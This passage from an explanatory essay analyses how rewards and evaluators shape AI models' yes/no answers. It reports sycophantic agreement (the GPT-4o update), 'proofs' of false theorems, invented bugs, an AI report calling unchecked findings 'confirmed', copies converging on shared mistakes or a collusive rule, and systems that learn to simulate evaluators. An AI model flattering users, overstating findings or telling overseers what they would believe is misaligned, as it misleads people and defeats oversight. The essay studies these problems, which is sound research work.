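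The asker can also make answerers compete instead of paying them to agree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which one AI system argues for yes, another argues for no, and a judge decides who wins. If the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, their payments always add up to zero, so the pair cannot profit by both saying yes. The system that argues for no also has a reason to expose a false yes.

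Debate can make a "no" answer more informative than a failed search would. For example, when the question is whether a logical formula can be satisfied, a "no" may have no short proof. In a debate, the system arguing for "yes" can win at once by producing a solution. If that system is good at finding solutions but produces none, its failure is evidence for "no". Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can check only simple steps could settle a far wider range of problems by judging a debate between perfect debaters than by checking proofs alone.

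A dishonest debater might make an argument that takes more computing power to refute than the honest debater has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses far more.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who had not read it. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

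These accuracy rates would still allow many false positives if true yeses were rare. Suppose the correct answer is yes for only 10% of questions, and a judge is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no. At 88% accuracy, about 55% of the judge's yeses would be false, and at 76%, about 74% would be. The share would be even higher for a judge who hopes to hear yes.

### When answerers share a mistake

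Two copies of one model often make the same mistake, and comparing their answers can't reveal it. Suppose the true answer to 200 of 1,000 questions is yes, and both copies say yes to those 200 and to the same 100 others. Their answers match every time on the same question and 58% of the time on different questions, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays each copy 0.42 per question. Without the mistakes, each would have earned only 0.32. The false yeses raise the pay because they bring the answers closer to an even split, which makes matches on different questions less common.

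The scheme also penalizes a copy that corrects its mistakes. If one copy learns the truth about the 100 false claims and the other doesn't, they match on 90% of shared questions and 62% of different ones, so both earn the difference, 0.28. Training on this payment would push the better-informed copy back toward the shared mistake.

The copies don't need to believe the claims they say yes to. If both say yes when a question has an even number of words and no otherwise, and half the questions have an even number, each copy earns 0.5, the most the scheme can pay. Kong and Schoenebeck's assumption that the questions are alike rules this out, but real questions differ in length, wording and topic. The copies could adopt the same rule without communicating.

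Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern. They compared groups of four copies of one model, after telling some of the copies to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Because the copies were told to deceive, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of sincere shared mistakes. But one copy's sincere mistake could help to predict another's in the same way.

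Asking the question in both forms detects a model that answers yes to everything, but not one whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly classifies a program as flawed will answer yes to "it has a flaw" and no to "it has no flaw".

Adding answerers helps only if they make different errors. If nine answerers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 questions. Nine copies that always make the same mistakes are wrong on one question in ten, and their unanimous answer looks just as convincing. Models from different developers should share fewer errors, but the earlier finding about nine leading models acting as judges suggests that much of the overlap remains.

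Debate at least gives the copy arguing for "no" an incentive to check the other's steps for the mistake. This may work if the error came from carelessness, but is less likely to if both copies learned the same false fact, since neither has the evidence to refute it. A third copy acting as judge would probably find the false claim plausible too. The asker can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from another developer and giving the debaters access to outside sources.

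## What has been observed in systems rewarded for finding something

A researcher could test whether rewarding "yes" causes false positives by training two copies of a model, one with a larger reward for "yes", and asking both the same questions. If that copy gave more false positives, the larger reward would be the likely cause. Most of the available evidence is less direct because it only measures how often a system wrongly answers "yes". Those errors could also come from the text the system learned from, the wording of the question or a lack of ability.

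### Code critics that invent bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to find faults in programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, then compared several critiques of each program, noting whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it included nitpicks or reported bugs that did not exist. A second model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT. Because the contractors had instructions to favor critiques that were accurate as well as complete, the reward did not depend simply on how many bugs a critique claimed.

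The researchers did add a payment for each claim at a later stage. They had CriticGPT write 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + b × number of comments.

Each comment points out one supposed problem and earns a bonus, b, whether or not the problem is real. Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1, and another has four comments and a predicted rating of 0.7. With b at 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1, but with b at 0.2, the longer one does, 1.5 to 1.4.

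Four sizes of bonus led to averages of about 2, 3, 4 and 5 comments per critique. Larger bonuses produced more complete lists of real problems, but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT stayed the same throughout, so the bonus must have caused the difference. However, the bonus affected only the choice among finished critiques, so the experiment doesn't show what a critic would learn if the bonus were part of its training.

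Without the search, CriticGPT made more accurate claims and was better at catching real bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. In signal detection terms, training improved the critic's ability to tell real bugs from imaginary ones (d′), while the bonus lowered its threshold for claiming one.

CriticGPT still produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than human reviewers did. One possible reason, apart from the reward, is that most of the programs in its training contained an inserted bug, so it had little practice with correct programs. But leaving out the programs with inserted bugs made the critic worse. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

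McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it claimed a problem, human reviewers agreed that it had found one that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic therefore seems to have found real faults that people had missed, although reading a critique may also make reviewers more likely to see a fault. In the other 76% of cases, reviewers did not find a problem that serious, but some of the critic's claims may have been true but minor.

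People can filter out some of the false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. They caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

### A reward that led a model to say no

A reward for finding faults can also make a model too reluctant to report them. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect security vulnerabilities in code, first using the written reasoning of two larger models. They then tried reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for recognising that code was vulnerable and naming the type of vulnerability, a lower one for recognising only that it was vulnerable, and the lowest for being completely wrong. After this training the model missed far more vulnerabilities, because it had become more inclined to call code harmless.

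The researchers suspect that the reward caused this. A yes had to include the right type to earn the full amount, while a no had nothing more to get right. The threshold rule gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a correct no earns 1, a correct yes earns 1 with the right type and 0.5 with the wrong type, and any other answer earns 0. If the model names the right type for a share c of the vulnerabilities it recognises, yes pays better than no when its belief that the code is vulnerable is above

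2 / (3 + c).

This threshold is 0.5 for a model that always names the right type, about 0.59 for one that does so 40% of the time, and 0.67 for one that never does. A shift of this size matters most in doubtful cases, and the researchers used only difficult examples, which the two larger models had failed to answer correctly.

The researchers did not test a different reward, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. They also describe a problem with the training method, which scored each attempt against the others and so gave the model neither reward nor penalty when every attempt failed. A model that called everything harmless could therefore miss a vulnerability on every attempt without any correction.

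Other reward designs treat the two kinds of error more evenly. *VULPO* (2025) describes a penalty of 1 both for missing a vulnerability and for reporting one that a patch has already fixed. But equal penalties don't guarantee a threshold of one half, because correct answers can earn further rewards for locating the relevant code and explaining it well. If those rewards are easier to earn with one answer than with the other, training still favors that answer. *From SFT to RL* (2026) sets out several rewards for the same task, from a simple one for detecting a vulnerability to one that uses another model to judge the reasoning. Comparing rewards in this way, with the training otherwise unchanged, could show how a reward affects each type of error.

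### Asking for a fault and counting false alarms

The wording of a request can produce much the same bias as a reward. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models became too strict when they were asked to judge whether a program met its requirements and also to justify the answer and propose a fix. They rejected many correct programs, while wrongly accepting relatively few faulty ones.

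Whether this is a bias toward yes or no depends on how the question is worded. A model that reports a fault in a correct program gives a false no to "does this program meet its requirements?" and a false yes to "does this program have a fault?" The longer request asked for a fix, which makes sense only if something is broken. The models' rewards did not change between the short and long requests, so a reviewer that invents faults is not by itself evidence of a badly chosen reward.

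The researchers proposed using the fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, an automatic check can run both versions and compare their behavior. This resembles rewarding a yes only when it comes with a proof, because the model's objection counts only if it passes a test.

As with planted questions, a reported fault may be real even though the answer key doesn't contain it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI proof checkers on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. The researchers count any other reported error as a false alarm, but note that some may be genuine mistakes that the paper's author never noticed or never mentioned. Their false-alarm figures are therefore upper limits.

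### "Proofs" of false theorems

A request for a proof also seems to call for a yes. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, gave ten language models 504 false mathematical statements and asked for proofs. They used a language model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, which a former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist then checked and refined. For example, one problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong.

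Another language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human graders 95% of the time on a sample of 250. An answer counted as a false proof if it claimed to prove the statement without identifying the flaw. The table gives results for six of the ten models. The last two columns cover only the problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original, true version.

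| Model | False proofs, all 504 statements | Original problems solved | False proofs when it solved the original | False proofs when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 37.6% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

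Petrov and colleagues call these false proofs sycophantic, meaning that the model goes along with the user's claim. But a model can also give a false proof because it fails to detect the flaw. Most models gave more false proofs when they could not solve the original problem, which suggests that lack of ability is part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, since GPT-5 "proved" more than a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it had solved.

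The wording of the request had a large effect on some models. Telling the models to check whether a problem was correct before solving it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by about 34 percentage points. The model could evidently recognise many of the flaws but did not look for them unless told to. After being told to check, it often proved the correct version of the statement without telling the user that the original was false. This avoids a false proof, but a user who doesn't read the answer closely could still believe the false statement.

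Training text is another possible explanation. Competition problems that begin "prove that" are almost always followed by something true, so a model trained on thousands of them could learn to treat the next one as true. The statements in BrokenMath are all false. Rewards may add to this tendency if developers train a model only on problems that have solutions, because the model is then never rewarded for saying that a statement is false. None of the experiments in *BrokenMath* varied the reward, so they can't separate these two possible causes.

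The researchers collected 13,000 suitable answers and further trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on a selection in which 90% of the answers dealt correctly with a false statement. The model's rate of false proofs fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The share of original problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

Asking a model to choose among its own answers helped only a little. When Qwen3-235B wrote four answers and picked the best, its rate of false proofs fell by 8.6 percentage points. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had picked an honest answer whenever there was one, but it often chose a confident false proof instead. Models also gave more false proofs, by up to 15.6 points, when the researchers made the false statement look like the model's own. The model was not deferring to a user's opinion in that case, so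 eagerness to please the user does not fully explain the false proofs.

All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at mathematics. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on a set of research-level questions. Despite this improvement, language models still frequently claimed to prove false statements in the same evaluation, which tested them on 87 such statements based on research papers from February to April 2026.

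### Agreement with users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, after changing the reward used in training. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. Agreeing with a user is a broader behavior than giving a false yes, but the two overlap whenever a user asks the model to confirm something untrue.

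OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes an update's sycophancy partly to user feedback. The update added a reward based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" clicks. A user who hopes to hear yes may well click "thumbs down" on an honest no, so this feedback can act as a bonus for yes. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits the earlier calculation, in which the effect of a bonus depended on its size relative to the reward for accuracy. Adding a reward for pleasing people and reducing the weight of the main reward both increase that ratio.

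The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI described it as an early assessment and said that several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, may have combined to cause the problem. Because OpenAI then withdrew the whole update, the return to the earlier model shows that something in the update was responsible, but not how much of the effect came from the feedback reward. Before the withdrawal, OpenAI had also softened the behavior by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, so instructions as well as rewards affect how much the model agrees with users. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

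OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the model's excessive agreement, and none was designed to measure it. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Because users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass.

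Research on human feedback suggests the same thing. Petrov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that human raters, and the reward models trained to imitate them, favor persuasive but untruthful answers. This is evidence about the reward itself, so it tells us more about the cause than a count of how often a model agrees. They also cite work by Ranaldi and Pucci, who found that models agree most readily when users express strong opinions. That finding is about how the question is worded, and it would hold whatever had caused the models' habit of agreeing.

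### Bug bounties

Bug bounties create a similar payment scheme for people: a software project rewards anyone who reports a genuine vulnerability, but usually pays nothing for a fruitless search or a mistaken report. If a report costs k to write and earns R when confirmed, reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance of confirmation is above k/R. With a bounty of $1,000 and a report that takes $100 worth of work, this threshold is 10%. If an AI system can write the report for $1, the threshold is 0.1%.

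The curl project, whose program for transferring data runs on billions of devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after poor reports written with AI became a serious burden during 2025. In a notice quoted in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". According to a headline carried in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, Google paused its own bounty for open-source software over poor AI-generated submissions.

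The quality of curl's reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that around 15–16% of reports described a genuine vulnerability, which matched or slightly exceeded the share in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. He also found that more of the remaining reports identified an ordinary bug. By then nearly every report showed signs of AI use, so the improvement did not come from driving away people who used AI.

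The end of the bounty may not explain the improvement, because other things changed at about the same time. The project moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for hosting software projects, and then back to HackerOne, a service for handling vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced the move back in late February in *curl security reporting moves back to Hackerone*. AI tools were also improving quickly. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change in their reports. The poll did not separate projects that paid bounties from those that didn't, but such a widespread improvement is more likely to come from better tools than from curl's decision to end its bounty.

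The number of reports also rose after the payments stopped, to about twice the 2025 rate. If money had been the main reason people reported, the number should have fallen. Some people may have wanted credit for finding a vulnerability, and cheaper AI tools could have made reporting easier by enough to outweigh the loss of the bounty. Curl's bounty was also already in place in 2024, when the share of genuine reports was healthy, so the reward alone doesn't explain the flood of bad reports in 2025. The flood more likely came from combining a reward for yes, no penalty for a false yes and a sharp drop in the effort needed to make one.

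AI systems have also overstated their findings in curl when no bounty was offered. The table compares vulnerability claims that the maintainers reviewed in 2026, after the bounty ended.

| Source of the claims | Claimed | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reports in one week of April | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Report by Mythos, an Anthropic model, in May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner in November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

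The weekly figure comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The numbers in the first two rows are too small to compare. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) notes that the AI report called all five of its findings "confirmed", although only the AI had confirmed them. The maintainers spent several hours examining the five and judged three to be false positives.

In the larger batch, the number of false positives depends on what a yes is supposed to mean. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 36 of the 45 findings were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs at all and 1 was completely wrong, since its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. That makes 40 of the 45 yeses false if a yes means "this is a vulnerability", but only 4 if it means "there is something here to fix". The reports were mostly right about the code but, in Stenberg's words, "way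 too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

A reward for serious findings could have produced that eagerness, but there is no direct evidence that it did. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic has not officially said which model the scanner uses. He also finds that AI systems are bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability, and adds that human reporters have the same difficulty. curl's maintainers had also begun to reject minor or unlikely problems that they would once have accepted as vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier.

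The maintainers must examine every one of these claims, while a person or company that submits a report saves itself no work by checking it first. A low threshold for saying yes makes sense when a false alarm is easy to check and a miss does serious harm, and the same scanner also led to the discovery of one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. But Stenberg describes the maintainers as strained and overloaded, even though invented reports had practically disappeared by the spring of 2026. In October 2026 the project began requiring public reporting of less serious vulnerabilities, partly so that more people could help assess them.

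## Why correct rewards may still not produce an honest oracle

The results so far show which answers earn an oracle the most. An asker gets an honest oracle only if training also produces a system that gives those answers, including on questions that nobody checks. Training can fail because the evaluator marks some answers incorrectly. Even if every mark is correct, the system may learn something other than honesty from them.

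### Mistakes by the evaluator

Suppose an answer earns 1 if the evaluator accepts it as correct and 0 otherwise. An oracle that knows the correct answer is no gains by saying yes only if the evaluator is more likely to accept a false yes than a true no. If she accepts 30% of false yeses and 80% of true noes, a false yes earns 0.3 on average and an honest no earns 0.8. The false yes would earn more only if she distrusted noes enough to accept fewer than 30% of the true ones.

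Smaller errors can mislead an unsure oracle. Let f be the chance that the evaluator concludes yes when the truth is no, and g the chance that she concludes no when the truth is yes. If both are below one half, the general threshold rule gives a threshold of

(1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f − g)).

When f and g are equal, the threshold stays at 1/2. When f is 30% and g is 10%, it falls to 1/3. Adding a bonus of two-thirds for every yes to a scheme that pays 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one would produce the same threshold. When f reaches 50%, the threshold is 0.

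Honesty earns the oracle the most only if it cannot predict which questions the evaluator will get wrong. Suppose the true answer to 1,000 questions is no, the oracle knows this, and the evaluator wrongly concludes yes on 100 of them. If the 100 errors are scattered at random, the oracle earns an average of 0.9 per question by saying no and 0.1 by saying yes, so it says no every time. If the 100 errors are all on questions about very long programs, the oracle earns more by saying yes to those and no to the rest. It then receives the full reward on every question while producing 100 false positives, whereas an honest oracle earns only 90% as much.

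Experiments on training broadly fit this distinction. In tests by Plesner and colleagues, a random error reversed all the rewards for a group of answers to one question, and so reversed the resulting update to the model. If this happens with probability e, the average update is (1 − 2e) times the correct one, so it still points in the right direction if e is below one half. Real training can be less robust. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which one model reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

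Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about the 50th training step, it accepted nearly every wrong answer, so the model had little left to learn from. The model did not exploit a different trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

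Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given everything the oracle can observe. They prove that if training includes such mistakes, a system that always gives the highest-reward answer must repeat them, so it is dishonest. Uneven random errors can also meet this definition. With f at 30% and g at 10%, an oracle that believes yes is 40% likely to be true should expect the evaluator to conclude yes 54% of the time, so the likelier verdict is yes even though the likelier truth is no.

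### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues use two models, one of how the world actually works and one of what the system believes about it. They judge whether an answer is truthful by the first model and whether it is honest by the second, given what the system observes. A system counts as truthful or honest only if all its answers are, in every situation it could face.

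They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide if the system's observations settle the answer and the system is capable enough to work it out. The referee with fallible linesmen fails the first condition, and the one who wrongly suspects bribery fails the second. The first condition requires observations that leave no real doubt, so no oracle, however capable, can meet it for a coin hidden under a cup.

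An asker can reward honesty even when these conditions fail, if her marks are always correct. Suppose a referee earns a reward for each correct call, and an infallible video review checks every call. He does best to make the call he thinks most likely to be right, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

The proof that the two coincide also requires that the answer affect nothing except the reward, so it doesn't cover a forecast that can cause a bankruptcy. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the system instead represents the world in terms that match no human concept, it may be unclear what an honest answer to a human question would be.

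### Two systems with the same training record

Correct marks make honesty the best policy during training, but another policy can do equally well. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every label is right, because the training programs are simple enough for the engineer to assess. Two quite different systems would get full marks:

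- **The honest system** gives its own best judgement of whether the program is correct.
- **The evaluation simulator** gives the answer it expects the engineer to give.

After training, someone asks whether a program is correct, and the program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Both systems detect the flaw. The honest system says the program is incorrect, but the simulator says it is correct because the engineer would have thought so. Both systems gave the same answers during training, so nothing in the training record could have warned the developers.

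The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The proof then has three steps:

1. In training, "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" always recommend the same thing.
2. A system that pursues the second goal perfectly therefore also performs perfectly in training, so the feedback gives no reason to reject it.
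3. In a situation where the evaluator would be mistaken, this system gives her mistaken answer.

According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The formal theorem applies only if the training is also "indifferent between robustly capable agents", meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any system that performs perfectly on the training situations. If a developer could prove that a training method always selects the honest system, the theorem would not apply, even if the method used only feedback about behaviour.

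Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the ambiguity. A simulator would state the probability that the evaluator will conclude yes, and a proper scoring rule applied to her verdicts would reward it for doing so.

The simulator gives the answer the evaluator would believe, so it reproduces both her false positives and her false negatives and has no general preference for yes. An asker who fears false positives should therefore consider which claims her evaluators would be too ready to believe.

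### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when its developers can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. People choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan could let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense take the tampering into account.

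Christiano and his co-authors consider adding a "reporter" to the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple plans that people fully understand, hoping it would also answer honestly about complicated ones. The reporter could become a direct translator, which puts the system's understanding into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. Both would give the same answers in training. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits the training data better because it copies their mistake.

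More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people always having sensors the system can't fool. They look for a training method that works in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method and another tries to describe a possible world in which it fails. Such a counterexample doesn't show that the method would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the system already understands may be the most natural way to answer.

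One way to favour the direct translator is to penalise behaviour typical of the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. The counterexample is a reporter that picks randomly among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video, using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers vary, but they still don't report the information the system holds. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this reporter would also be simpler than the direct translator.

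### Whether training favours the honest system

The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how likely a simulator is. A developer might accept a small risk, so in practice it matters which kind of system training tends to produce.

Some evidence suggests that training can correct for mistaken feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that neural networks tend to fit simpler patterns first. If a model already has a concept of truth, "say what is true" might be simpler to learn than the details of what an evaluator believes. They also cite a 2023 study by Burns and others, in which strong models trained on labels from weaker models became more accurate than the labels, which would be surprising if they had only learned to imitate the weaker models. But the strong models did copy some of the errors. Harris and colleagues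 expect errors to persist when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, explains much of the feedback.

The model's tendencies before this training may matter too. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of training, when several kinds of solution to a problem are equally correct, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. Their analysis concerns solutions to a single problem, so it is only suggestive here, but it raises the possibility that when honesty and simulation earn the same reward, whichever the model tended toward at the start will replace the other.

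Harris and colleagues tested another approach, telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. A 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while approving it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so approval sometimes received the higher reward. Some copies of the model also received a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed.

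| Model | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

If all values of s were equally likely, a false yes and an honest no paid the same on average, so it isn't surprising that training without labels hardly changed the model. For the last row, the researchers told the trained model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, a condition absent from training. The result is an average of nine runs, and the model learned to use the labels in six of them. The method also requires developers to know how reliable the feedback is on each question. The researchers knew because they had set the reliability themselves, but a developer whose evaluators overlook subtle flaws may not know when this happens.

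### Looking inside the system

The theorem covers only feedback about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a developer who can read a model's beliefs directly and reward it for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could try this with tools that interpret a model's internals, but they warn that AI systems may not have beliefs in a form people can interpret.

Harris and colleagues cite two encouraging findings, which suggest that language models often contain information about the truth that is missing from their answers. In a 2023 study, Azaria and Mitchell used a model's internal signals to predict whether a statement it had generated was true, even when the text was misleading. A 2022 study by Burns and others found patterns related to truth inside models without using labelled answers.

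Access to internals doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the vault example, the reporter already shares the system's internal computation but can still become a human simulator. A detector trained on easy questions has the same weakness. It could be tracking what the model believes or what a person would believe, since the two match on easy questions. To tell which, developers would need either questions where the two differ and the developers know the truth, or a good enough understanding of the internals.

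### Systems that do not pursue reward

The argument so far depends on treating the highest-reward policy as the target of training. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system usually won't care mainly about reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

One argument against Turner is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as their aim. Some proofs show that learning algorithms reach the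 policy with the highest reward, but he argues that their conditions don't hold for real systems, which can't try every action.

Turner holds this view tentatively. He expects some systems to care about reward as a secondary aim, and he had not analysed how starting from a language model might change the result. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that directly strengthen actions that scored well, which include common ways of training language models. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued instead that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

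Many results about payments don't depend on this dispute. If every yes earns more than every no, training strengthens yes whether or not the model has any idea of reward. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, because kinds of answer that score above average become more common. The thresholds also still hold as predictions about training, if the model tries both answers often enough and can tell stronger evidence from weaker. A perfect checker never rewards a false yes, so training never directly strengthens false yeses.

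Trial and error can make an answer more likely only if the model sometimes gives it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability never appears, however large its reward. Rewarding abstention therefore has no effect on a model that never answers "I don't know" until its developers get it to abstain another way, such as by showing it examples.

Results that depend on the oracle anticipating its payments are less secure. Announcing a larger penalty immediately changes the best answer for an oracle that reasons about payments, but a model acting from habit may answer as before. To use tactics such as choosing hard-to-check claims or steering the asker toward a predictable treatment, the system must reason about its reward or find the tactic by trial and error.

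Habit can also help the asker, because a model that is honest out of habit may stay honest when nobody is checking. A system that pursues reward has a reason to be honest only while it expects reliable checks. But tests of o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers can't assume their models act only out of habit.
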